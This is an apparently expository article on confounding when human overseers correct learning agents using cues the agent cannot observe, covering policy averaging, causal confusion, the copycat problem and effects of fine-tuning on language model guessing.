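# Confounding when human overseers act on information a learning agent cannot observe

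## How people correct learning agents, and where hidden information enters

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and improves its choices from data. It may, for example, steer a car, move a robot arm or guide a drone. While the agent is still unreliable, a person called the overseer often watches it, ready to take control. Developers rely on these takeovers for safety, and many also train the agent on them, because a correction carries information about what the agent was doing wrong.

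A problem arises when the overseer acts on something the agent's sensors do not register, such as a siren, a smell of burning, or a phone call, because the training data then includes the correction but not its cause. This is a case of confounding, the statistical problem in which a common cause makes two things correlated although neither causes the other.

### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

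A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick actions. It takes in the agent's observation and returns an action or probabilities over actions. The observation is everything the designers feed to the agent, such as camera images, speed, and perhaps a record of the last few seconds. The state is the full condition of the world at that moment. An observation almost always contains less information than the state.

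Reinforcement learning trains a policy using a reward, a number that scores each step. The agent tries actions, and training shifts the policy toward those that bring the highest total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Behavior cloning uses no reward. It trains a policy on expert demonstrations to predict the expert's action from each observation.

Errors compound in cloning because a small error takes the agent into a situation that the expert never visited, where it errs more. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) restates the standard result that the accumulated shortfall grows with the square of the task's length, but only in proportion to the length if experts also supply actions for the situations the agent gets into. This is why researchers are interested in overseers.

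### One round of correction

Experts can supply those actions in several ways. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, distinguishes algorithms that query an expert for labels, robots that request help, and people who take control on their own judgment. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues formulated a version with human takeovers in *HG-DAgger* (2018), and later work still refers to their formulation.

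In each round, the agent acts while the overseer watches and decides at each moment whether to leave it alone. The overseer decides using a mental rule called the gate. If the overseer takes over, their actions go to the controls until they hand control back to the agent. A log stores the steps. After a batch of runs, training updates the policy on the enlarged dataset, and the next round begins with the new policy. When Kelly and colleagues did this with a real car, the human took over by turning the steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. They began with 10,000 steps of ordinary demonstration and added up to 2,000 corrected steps in each of five further rounds.

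The combined behavior of human and agent is

π(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

where x is the state, o is the agent's observation of it, π_H is the human's policy, π_N is the agent's, and g is the gate, equal to 1 when the overseer judges the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. The gate and the human's policy depend on x. The agent's policy depends on o. The training file then pairs o with the human's action, and whatever part of x the observation leaves out is gone from the record. Hidden information enters at this step. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge as much: a human expert, they write, has many channels of information that the agent lacks. In their driving task the agent received seven numbers (its position, heading and speed, and its distances to the lane edges and to the nearest obstacle in each lane), while the human looked at the road.

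Logs differ in what else they record. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) log the state, the robot's action, the human's action if there was one, and the next state. They also treat steps without a takeover as evidence, since an overseer who leaves the robot alone is presumably content with it. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, a paper on drones, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) log the policy's proposed action separately from the action the aircraft executed, and flag overrides. Neither log records the reason for a takeover. Conrad, Panda and colleagues note that a remote pilot may know of airspace constraints or traffic on which the onboard system has no data, and that the policy may have no information about who took over or why.

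All such logs are mixed-control data, meaning the agent controlled some steps and the human controlled the others. Learning is on-policy when the agent's current policy produced the data and off-policy when another policy did. Learning from takeovers is therefore at least partly off-policy.

The gate is usually unknown, so researchers must guess its form. Korkmaz and Bıyık suppose that people take over when their own preferred action looks better than what they expect the robot to do, by enough to justify the effort of stepping in. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot over 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. The quality of the robot's current action barely distinguished moments of takeover from other moments. People stepped in when progress had stalled over time, and their corrections were often worse than the actions of a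 well-trained reference policy. An agent that receives only the current frame would therefore miss part of the reason for a takeover, even if the frame showed the whole scene. Both models of the gate, though, compute it from states and actions available to the robot, so neither can account for a takeover prompted by something only the person knows about, such as a phone call.

### Three uses of a takeover

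The simplest way to use a correction is as a demonstration. Kelly and colleagues add only the human-controlled steps to the training set and clone them. The practice is still in use. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, observes that earlier methods typically assume that human corrections are optimal and so use them directly as expert data. Some systems combine this with reinforcement learning. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), one of them, HIL-SERL, stores corrected steps with both its demonstrations and its ordinary experience.

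A takeover can also serve as a penalty. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. It would be better for the car to learn to avoid such situations than to learn to slam on the brakes. Their method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to steps that don't lead to one, then uses reinforcement learning to find behavior that avoids takeovers. The method assumes only that people are more likely to take over when the agent acts badly, so the corrections themselves don't have to be good.

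The last use of human takeovers is as labels for predicting future ones. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a sidewalk robot on a log covering 17.4 km and 1,926 disengagements, in which the human switched the autonomy off. The log recorded the camera image, the steering command and whether the human had disengaged the autonomy. A neural network learned to predict the probability of a disengagement at each coming step from the current image and a planned series of steering commands. The robot followed the plan with the lowest total predicted probability. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), a more recent variant, uses a learned function to score how likely the human would be to step in, given the state and the robot's action.

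*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used a human overseer's decisions both as penalties for the agent and as training labels for a classifier. The overseer watched the agent play Atari games for four and a half hours, replaced its catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalized it for each. The classifier, trained on the log, then took over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and cut the death rate in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The conditions were favorable because the classifier received the same game screen the overseer saw, and the reasons for each block were visible on it. Kahn and colleagues' overseer likewise stepped in for obstacles, streets and driveways, which a front camera can mostly pick up. The reasons for intervening on public roads are harder to observe.

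### A siren the car cannot hear

Suppose a test car approaches a green light with a safety driver at the wheel. An ambulance is coming along the cross street, hidden by a building. The driver hears the siren and brakes. Other motorists have also heard it and pulled over to the kerb. The car has cameras, radar and lidar, but no microphone. Its log shows a green light, a clear lane, a row of cars at the kerb, and a human who braked hard.

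*Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (Greer, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) points out that human drivers routinely use sirens, horns and shouts, yet large driving datasets rarely include audio and learned perception systems mostly do without it. *AcousticBEV* (Liu, Wang and Adeola, 2026) also calls acoustic sensing in vehicles largely underexplored. The example does not fit the cars in Waymo's driverless ride service, which have external audio receivers. Waymo (2026) reports that these can often pick up a siren, and the direction in which it is moving, before the ambulance comes into view.

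The car without a microphone learns a different wrong lesson from each use of the takeover. Cloning teaches it to brake at a green light when there are cars at the kerb. The penalty discourages driving through at normal speed, which would have been fine on most other days. Luo and colleagues' assumption holds here, since driving on was a bad action, but the observation doesn't show what made it bad. A predictor of takeovers estimates a higher chance of one on streets with cars at the kerb.

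In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to determine the second. Here, "siren" means the approaching ambulance and its noise together. Arrows run from the siren to the takeover, because the driver brakes on hearing it, to the kerbside traffic, because motorists pull over, and to danger, because the ambulance may cross the car's path. No arrow runs from the kerbside traffic to the takeover, because this driver would have braked on an empty street as well. The siren is a hidden cue, which is information that influenced the overseer but is absent from the agent's observation. The kerbside traffic is a proxy feature, which is visible and regularly present when the driver brakes but is not the driver's reason for braking.

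The siren is also a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so creates an association between them that is not the effect of one on the other. Here the association is between kerbside traffic and braking. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) uses the word only for variables that the modeller does not observe. The siren fits that narrower definition too, because the driver heard it but a learner working from the car's log has no record of it.

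Causal inference has a notation that distinguishes such a tie from a real effect. P(brake | cars at the kerb) is the probability of braking when one observes cars at the kerb. P(brake | do(cars at the kerb)) is the probability when somebody puts them there. If a film crew parked a dozen cars along the street on a quiet morning, the safety driver would drive past them, so the second probability is low even if the first is high. In causal inference, an intervention means setting a variable from outside, written do(x), whereas many robotics papers use the word for a takeover.

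Hard braking lowers the danger, but near-collisions in the log will cluster around hard braking because the siren brings on both. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses whether braking hard would avoid an accident as its standard example of a question about doing, as opposed to seeing. It also works through an invented clinic in which the two kinds of question get opposite answers. Patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment A to everyone at 0.8 or above and treatment B to the rest, and a learner that studies the records cannot see age. Patients below 0.4 recover if they get A, and patients below 0.3 recover if they get B. In the records, nobody on A recovers, since only the oldest received it, while 37.5% of those on B do. Assigning treatments regardless of age would cure 40% of patients on A and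 30% of those on B. A learner that mistakes the recovery rates in the records for the treatments' effects therefore picks B, the worse treatment.

### Who has the cue

In the siren story the human has the cue and the agent lacks it. Two neighboring situations produce similar failures and need different cures.

Sometimes the agent can observe the right cue but learns to rely on something else. A car with microphones could still learn to brake for cars at the kerb if they predict braking about as well as the siren does in its training data. In this error, called causal confusion, the imitator relies on features that correlate with the expert's actions but do not cause them.

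Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) note in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that popular imitation methods assume the learner observes everything the expert used. This assumption is false when only the human has the cue. Swamy gives the example of a stop sign that a car's sensors miss. In general the problem has no solution, because a car with no trace of the sign has no reason to stop. But sometimes the surroundings reveal the cue after a few moments, for instance when all the other cars slow down.

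It can also happen that neither party takes the cue into account. Swamy's example is a pilot who means to fly a quadcopter straight through a persistent wind. The recorded flight swerves. A learner that copies the swerves adds them to those that the wind will cause anyway. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, write both kinds of hidden influence into one equation:

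a = π_E(s, u) + e

In Shao and colleagues' model, the recorded action a is the expert's policy π_E applied to the recorded state s and a context u that only the expert knows, plus a disturbance e that neither the expert nor the learner knows. In their airline example, u is the season and outside events, which the experts consider when they set profit margins, and e is the fluctuating operating cost that moves the actual ticket price. The disturbance affects the states as well as the actions, so it does not average out in a large dataset. Shao and colleagues stress that such problems can occur together. For example, a safety driver may brake for a siren while a crosswind pushes the car.

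### Why the missing reason matters for oversight

Overseers usually leave at some point. Policies trained by Kelly and colleagues' method run without human help at test time, and in the Atari experiments the human stopped watching once the classifier performed well. The test car cannot hear, so until the safety driver leaves, only the driver can hear a siren. After that, the car has to rely on past corrections to handle ambulances, and the data on those corrections never included the siren.

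An agent cannot learn when to expect a correction if it cannot learn the reason for it. If a car cannot detect sirens, two moments that differ only in whether a siren is sounding give it the same observation. A takeover predictor must therefore assign both moments the same probability, somewhere between the two true values. Depending on where the designers set the threshold for slowing down, the car will either slow down for rows of parked delivery vans or drive on toward ambulances. A falling takeover rate does not show which of these the car has learned to do, or whether it has learned anything about sirens, because the rate also falls when there happen to be fewer sirens during the test drives.

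## What a hidden cue does to the learned policy

If a car cannot detect sirens, behavior cloning teaches it a single braking probability, which averages how often its safety driver brakes with and without a siren. The average is weighted by how often sirens sounded on the streets where the car gathered its data, so it can be badly wrong elsewhere.

### The averaging formula

Let o be the agent's observation, u the hidden cue and a the human's action. For each logged step, behavior cloning usually penalizes the policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's action. Over all the steps that share an observation o, the average penalty is lowest when the policy gives each action the same share that it has in the log. This share is p(a | o), and the rules of probability split it up as

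p(a | o) = Σ_u p(a | o, u) · p(u | o)

Here p(a | o, u) is the probability that the human takes action a when the agent observes o and the cue is u, and p(u | o) is how often the cue is u when the agent observes o. The sum runs over all values of the cue. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove a general version of this result for teachers who see more than the learner, and call it policy averaging.

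The two factors can change separately. p(a | o, u) depends on the driver, who brakes for sirens in any city, and p(u | o) on the city. If sirens become rarer, or the streets look different when one is sounding, p(u | o) changes and so does p(a | o), even though the driver reacts to sirens as before. The trained policy, however, keeps the old average. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives an extreme case in which a person demonstrates a path around an obstacle that the robot cannot observe, and the robot then makes the same detour when there is no obstacle.

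A learner can sometimes copy its teacher perfectly despite hidden information. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) give a sufficient condition in *RAIL*: given what the learner observes, the rest of what the teacher observes makes no difference to the teacher's action. This holds if the cue is irrelevant or can be inferred from what the learner observes. It fails if two states look the same to the learner but the teacher acts differently in them, and the lowest achievable training loss is then above zero.

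Averaging an expert's good decisions can also produce a bad policy. Weihs and colleagues imagine a row of doors. One door needs a code and gives a reward of 1. The others are unlocked, and one of them gives 2 while the rest give −2. An expert who knows which door gives 2 opens it every time. A learner that copies this expert without knowing the right door picks an unlocked door at random, so with four doors in total its average reward is −2/3. It would do better to work out the code and get the reward of 1, but the expert never demonstrated that.

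### Unexplained corrections

Suppose the test car approaches 1,000 junctions, and a siren is sounding at 100 of them. The driver takes over and brakes at 90 of those 100, and at 10 of the other 900 for assorted other reasons. Suppose also that nothing visible goes together with the siren. The formula then gives the same takeover rate for every junction:

(90/100) × 0.1 + (10/900) × 0.9 = 0.10

The car's behavior depends on how its policy turns this 10% probability into actions. A policy that samples its actions brakes randomly at one junction in ten, so on average it brakes for 10 of the 100 sirens and at 90 of the 900 junctions without one. A policy that picks the most likely action never brakes. If the designers instead trained the policy to output a brake pressure with the smallest squared error, it would brake at every junction with about a tenth of the driver's usual force.

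These corrections look to the learner like noise in the driver's behavior, although the driver had a good reason for nearly all of them.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports this failure on a real two-armed robot. The task was to pick up a block with the nearer hand and place it elsewhere, but the block lay outside the robot's initial field of view. In one set of demonstrations, the operator stood in the room, could see the block, and reached for it directly. The policy trained on these chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials, the rate expected by chance. In another set, the operator shared the robot's view but had learned beforehand where the block was, and the resulting policy scored 53%. In a third set, operators made the robot lean over until the block appeared on camera before they chose an arm, and the policy trained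 on these chose correctly every time.

These people were demonstrating the task, not correcting a robot, but the mechanism is the same. Matching the camera views was not enough because the recording still lacked the operator's prior knowledge.

### Misattributed corrections

The cue usually correlates with something the agent can see. Suppose the driver responds only to the siren, and other motorists have stopped at the kerb in 80% of the approaches with a siren and 10% of those without. The 1,000 approaches then divide as follows.

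| Siren | Cars at the kerb | Approaches | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 72 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 18 |
| No | Yes | 90 | 1 |
| No | No | 810 | 9 |

The log does not record sirens. The driver took over on 73 of the 170 approaches with cars stopped at the kerb (43%) and on 27 of the 830 approaches without them (3%). The agent learns these two rates, so it attributes to the stopped cars the takeovers that the driver made because of the siren.

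This improves the car's performance on the streets where it trained. A policy that samples its actions now brakes at about 35% of junctions with a siren, up from 10%, and at about 7% of those without one, down from 10%. A developer who tested the car there would see the error rates fall and might conclude that it was learning to deal with ambulances.

Now move the car to a district where half of all junctions have cars at the kerb, whether or not there is a siren, and where sirens occur in only 1% of approaches. The learned rates come along unchanged, so the agent brakes at

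0.5 × 43% + 0.5 × 3% ≈ 23%

of junctions. The driver would brake at about 2%. Out of 1,000 approaches, 10 have a siren. The driver would brake for 9 of them and at 11 other junctions. The agent brakes at about 231 junctions, and only two or three of those have a siren. It therefore brakes more than ten times as often as the driver and still misses most of the ambulances.

A policy that picks the most likely action would avoid the false alarms in this example, because 43% is less than half, but it would also never brake for an ambulance. It would give false alarms if cars had stopped at 5% of the siren-free junctions in training instead of 10%. The learned braking rate with cars at the kerb would then have been 58%, so the policy would brake at every junction with such cars, which is half the junctions in the new district.

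*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure in a simulated four-legged robot in a windy maze. The imitator cannot observe the robot's heading, but receives a compass reading that the wind disturbs. Methods that use the compass fail to separate the wind's effect from the robot's heading, and their policies steer the robot into walls when the wind changes direction. Causal methods leave the compass out and learn to navigate from position, joint angles and velocities. Discarding a visible feature can help, although here the remaining observations were sufficient to solve the task. The test car would gain less from ignoring stopped cars, since it has nothing else that indicates a siren.

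### The same takeovers as penalties

Scoring takeovers as penalties does not avoid the averaging. If each takeover counts as −1, everything else counts as 0, and training looks only one step ahead, the value of an action is minus the probability that a takeover follows it. With the numbers above, driving on has a value of about −0.43 when there are cars at the kerb and about −0.03 when there are none.

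Both are correct averages for the training streets. In the new district, the value of driving on is about −0.02 with or without cars at the kerb.

The error can grow when the agent acts on these values, because reinforcement learning seeks the best action instead of reproducing how often each action occurred. Suppose slowing down always prevents a takeover but carries a penalty of 0.1 for lost time. The agent then slows down wherever there are cars at the kerb, since −0.1 is better than −0.43. In the new district it slows down at half of all junctions, while the sampling policy cloned from the same takeovers brakes at 23%. The agent also drives straight on whenever an ambulance approaches and the kerb is empty.

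This calculation covers one step and treats the takeover as the outcome. In full value learning, the human's own actions enter the estimates. Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022) point out in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* that these estimates become biased when a driver has acted on information the sensors did not record, such as a slippery road or traffic news on the radio.

### What more data can cure

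More data would reduce only some of the car's errors. With 170 approaches, the estimate of 43% has a sampling margin of about 7 percentage points either way, and a hundred times as many approaches would cut that to less than one point. More takeovers in situations that the agent gets itself into would also reduce the compounding errors of cloning. But a more precise estimate of 43% is still an average of 90% and 1%, and the car cannot learn from further approaches which of the two applies. The Maniformer team likewise writes that more data cannot make up for a missing visual cue. Its experiment did not vary the number of demonstrations, so the support for this claim comes from the averaging formula.

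Data from more varied places, by contrast, would weaken the learned link between stopped cars and takeovers. If the developers pooled 1,000 approaches from each of the two districts, the learned takeover rate would fall to about 12% with cars at the kerb and stay near 3% without them. Adding many more districts like the new one would bring the two rates closer still. The car would gradually stop braking for stopped cars, but it would not start braking for ambulances, because the corrections it had misattributed to stopped cars would now be unexplained.

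A change of district is also hard to separate from confounding in practice. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) treat the two together in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. Their example is unrecorded road or weather conditions that affect both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident. Their method combines several datasets, but it needs extra variables with known causal roles and assumptions about which mechanisms stay the same between places. Lange and Kording (2025) say more generally, in *Causality in the human niche*, that confounding calls for expert knowledge or a different kind of data, "not just a greater quantity".

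An agent that receives its own past actions as input faces a further problem. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's record opens each box with probability one half, as the averaging formula requires. It then predicts with certainty that the box it opened holds the prize, because every box the expert opened did, and the model treats its own random choice as if the expert had made it.

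The test car could go wrong in the same way. In its log, 90% of the braking happened during a siren, so a car that braked by chance would treat its own braking as a sign of a siren and tend to keep braking. Ortega and colleagues note that more data or a more flexible model doesn't remove this bias. It goes away if an expert supplies the right action during the agent's own runs. The car would then stop inferring a siren from its own braking, but it still couldn't hear one.

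### Language models that copy better-informed writers

The averaging formula also applies when the human's action is text. Supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning in which developers train a language model to reproduce answers written by people or by another model. Here o is the question, a is the answer and u is what the writer knew. A writer who knows somebody's birthday states it. A model that never learned the birthday can at best reproduce the distribution of dates that such writers give, and it answers by sampling from it.

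The GPT-3-era forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* notes that drawing from this average amounts to guessing the missing fact and then writing as confidently as someone who had observed it, and that this failure is silent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports an example that fits this description. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

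John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that models learn this habit from fine-tuning itself. In his example, as recounted by the news site The Decoder, the training data might pair a question about the name of the Han Solo film with the correct answer, "Solo". A model that has never encountered the film learns from this to answer questions whether or not it has the relevant information.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea on a model with 4 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they split each training answer into single claims and quizzed the model to find out which ones it already knew. They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. In the remaining answers, the model already knew all, half or none of the factual claims, depending on the set. They asked each fine-tuned version for biographies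 of 500 people. The version trained only on known claims declined 214 times, the half-and-half version 13 times and the version trained on unknown claims 4 times. When the models answered, evidence supported 52%, 40% and 39% of their claims, respectively.

The refusals are strong evidence that copying better-informed writers teaches guessing, since all three versions had seen the same number of examples of declining to answer. But the test has weaknesses. The answers made of unknown claims were also shorter, and going from half unknown to all unknown made almost no difference. The cautious version also gave fewer correct claims in total. In a related test, Becker and colleagues found that a model trained on known claims refused more unanswerable questions than one trained the standard way, but also more answerable ones.

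Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a different explanation for part of the damage. When they fine-tuned models on a mixture of known and unknown facts, accuracy on other facts the models already knew fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but it stayed stable when all the training facts were known. If the cause were a learned habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer, any unknown fact should do similar harm. To test this, they taught a model invented facts about places. Accuracy fell by 39 points when the facts used a million place names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", but by at most 4 points when random identifiers replaced the names. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

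This result limits what cloning can explain, but it concerns a different error. Kaplan and colleagues count wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, while Becker and colleagues' refusal counts show whether a model declines when it lacks the answer. Both effects can occur in the same training run.

The hidden information can also be the solution to a problem. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a model write out solutions to mathematics problems, either unaided or with a correct solution in view. On a sample of 100 problems, answers averaged 182.5 words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" without the solution and 8.8 with it. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, either all unaided or all written with the solution in view. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems,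 fell from 55% to 51% after training on the unaided answers and to 20% after training on the others. Every training answer was correct, so the harm came from how the model wrote when it already had the solution. Those answers were also much shorter, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the missing expressions of doubt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, suggests that giving the teacher extra information is riskier the more that information presupposes the solution.

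Kalai and colleagues trace some guessing also to the stage before fine-tuning, when a model learns from a large body of text. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the resulting model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also point out that most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models for high scores reward guessing. Fine-tuning only on what a model already knows would leave both causes in place.

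## Causal confusion: learning from the wrong visible feature

In causal confusion, unlike in the siren example, the agent can observe the driver's real reason but relies on something else that predicts the driver's actions. Researchers have developed several remedies, which might seem to suit hidden cues as well, since in both cases the agent relies on a feature that was not the driver's reason.

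### The brake light

The standard example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). Two identical neural networks learn to drive by behavior cloning. One receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well on recorded drives. On the road, the network with the covered dashboard drives well, but the other brakes only if the light is already on.

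Suppose the log has ten steps per second, and the driver brakes for three seconds while a pedestrian crosses. At each step, the light is on if the driver was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first braking step and at the first step after the driver releases the pedal, and right at every other step. But a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, because nothing turns the light on.

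Such features are common in driving because each action changes what the agent observes next. The pedestrian who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there, so the driver is still braking, and the brake light is on because of the earlier braking. In de Haan and colleagues' causal diagram, the previous state and action influence everything in the current observation, so they confound the relationship between the brake light and the current action even though nothing is missing from the camera image.

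Testing on held-out demonstrations does not expose the error, because the expert was driving in those too and the light still followed the expert's braking. A causal intervention would expose it, because switching the light on and off by hand would not change the expert's braking, so P(brake | do(light on)) equals P(brake | do(light off)).

### Tests with the previous action added

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained some networks with the expert's previous action added to the input, shown in the Atari games as a small symbol on the screen. They trained other networks of the same design on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

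All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that also received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, adding the previous action reduced the prediction error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the game score.

The experimenters planted the misleading feature in these tasks. For a more natural case, they reproduce a result from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent positions. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts held-out demonstrations, so lower is better.

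| Policy | Perplexity | Distance driven | Takeovers | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better than the one without it, but drove just over half as far and needed more than twice as many takeovers. The takeover counts have wide margins (2.94 ± 1.79 against 1.30 ± 0.78), and the comparison does not identify which feature misled the policy. Still, a developer who chose between the two by prediction error would have picked the policy that drove worse.

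### Searching for the right features

Standard methods of causal discovery can fail to identify the expert's reasons from the log. They check whether a feature still carries information about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar. Taken alone, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the planted feature carried 0.654. Given the previous step, all three carried less than 0.03 bits, and the planted feature carried the most. The check fails because the previous state and action fully determine the car's current position and speed, so observing these adds almost no information.

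The alternative is to try out candidate sets of causes. A mask is a list with a one or a zero for each feature, which switches the feature on or off. The first step is to train a single network that works with any mask:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here X is the list of features, G is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a feature with a zero in the mask reaches the network f as zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a feature that is off from one whose value is zero. During training, the network learns to predict the expert's action from the features that randomly drawn masks leave on. After training, choosing a mask selects a policy, such as one that uses the brake light or one that uses only the view of the road.

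The second step is to look for the best mask. If an expert is available, the agent acts under random masks, and the program picks out the situations in which the masks lead to the most different actions. One example would be a car rolling toward a pedestrian with its brake light off. The expert supplies the right action for each situation, and the program scores masks by how well their policies match the expert's actions.

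If there is no expert to ask, the agent uses one mask for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression over all episodes so far estimates how much each feature adds to the reward. The program then draws the next mask, favoring features with high estimates, and repeats the cycle. At the end it keeps the mask with the highest estimated reward.

The reward-based search found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. The search then produced policies that performed as well as one that had never received the previous action in Pong and UpNDown, and closed part of the performance gap in Enduro. Expert queries helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

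With n features there are 2^n masks, which is more than a billion for the 30 numbers that describe a Pong screen. The regression avoids trying them all but assumes that the contributions of separate features can be added together. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a search for causes into a more recent robot policy. The policy's image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers, and the paper states that trying every mask is intractable.

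The search also works best if each feature represents one thing. If a single number blends the pedestrian with the brake light, a mask must keep both or drop both. De Haan and colleagues measured the effect by blending the three inputs of MountainCar. After 20 expert queries, the reward was −165 with blended inputs and −140 with separate ones. The true cause must also be among the inputs, because a mask can only select from them.

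### The copycat problem

The planted feature in all these tests was the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that a policy can infer the previous action from several recent frames, even if nobody plants it. Their example is a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right at every step of this recording except one, but on the road it would never set off. They call this the copycat problem.

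To detect it, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, first on the expert's runs and then on the imitator's. In all six simulated robots, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the prediction error on the imitator's runs was about an eighth of the error on the expert's. More predictable imitators tended to earn less reward. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

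Removing the history would not solve this, because a single frame did not show how fast the robots' joints were moving. Policies with history earned more than policies without it in five of the six tasks. Wen and colleagues therefore keep the history and remove only the information that serves for copying. Their system has three networks:

- An encoder turns the recent observations into a summary, e_t.
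- A decoder predicts the current action, a_t, from the summary.
- An adversary tries to recover the previous action, a_{t−1}, from the summary, and training rewards the encoder for making it fail.

The adversary receives both the summary and the current action. If it received only the summary, the encoder would have to delete everything related to the previous action, including much of what the decoder needs, since the right action now is usually close to the right action a moment ago. When the adversary also has the current action, deleting information that the two actions share doesn't increase its uncertainty, so the encoder deletes only the other information about the previous action. Formally, the encoder maximizes H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t), the uncertainty about the previous action that remains given the summary and the current action. A further penalty limits the total information in the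 summary.

This raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where the expert earned 1,780, but only from 565 to 671 in a simulated humanoid task, where the expert earned 4,963. The method needs neither rewards nor an expert during training, but the developers must know in advance which feature is misleading. Wen and colleagues also report no significant improvement when the inputs were images.

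Expert labels for the agent's own runs often worked better. In a two-legged walking task, 1,000 such labels brought the reward to 2,170, compared with 1,296 for the adversarial method. This is encouraging for training on takeovers, as long as the overseer's reason is visible to the agent. Each time a car rolls toward a pedestrian with its brake light off and the overseer brakes, the takeover adds an example to the log in which the light predicts the wrong action.

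### Masking by varying the initial state

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose the mask before training the policy, without rewards or expert queries. Developers can usually decide how each demonstration begins, so the method sets the initial state at random to ensure that nothing earlier influenced it. It then masks each visible feature unless some part of the initial state is statistically related both to the feature's first value and to the expert's actions over the next few steps.

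One of their tasks is CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In the corner of the image, they added a square whose color shows the previous action. At the start of a run, the color is unrelated to the position of the cart or the angle of the pole, so the method masks the square. It keeps the features that show the cart and the pole because both these features and the expert's actions depend on the initial state.

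Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the method does not mask a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes, among other things, that how the expert decides does not change over time. The method may still leave some misleading features unmasked. In CartPole, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one trained on images in which a person had covered the square. In a task with a two-jointed arm, a gap remained, probably because the encoder had not separated the features cleanly.

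Another method, OREO, hides whole objects at random during training instead of looking for a particular misleading feature. *GABRIL* (2025) reports that OREO works better when combined with recordings of where people look.

### Evidence from current robots and driving systems

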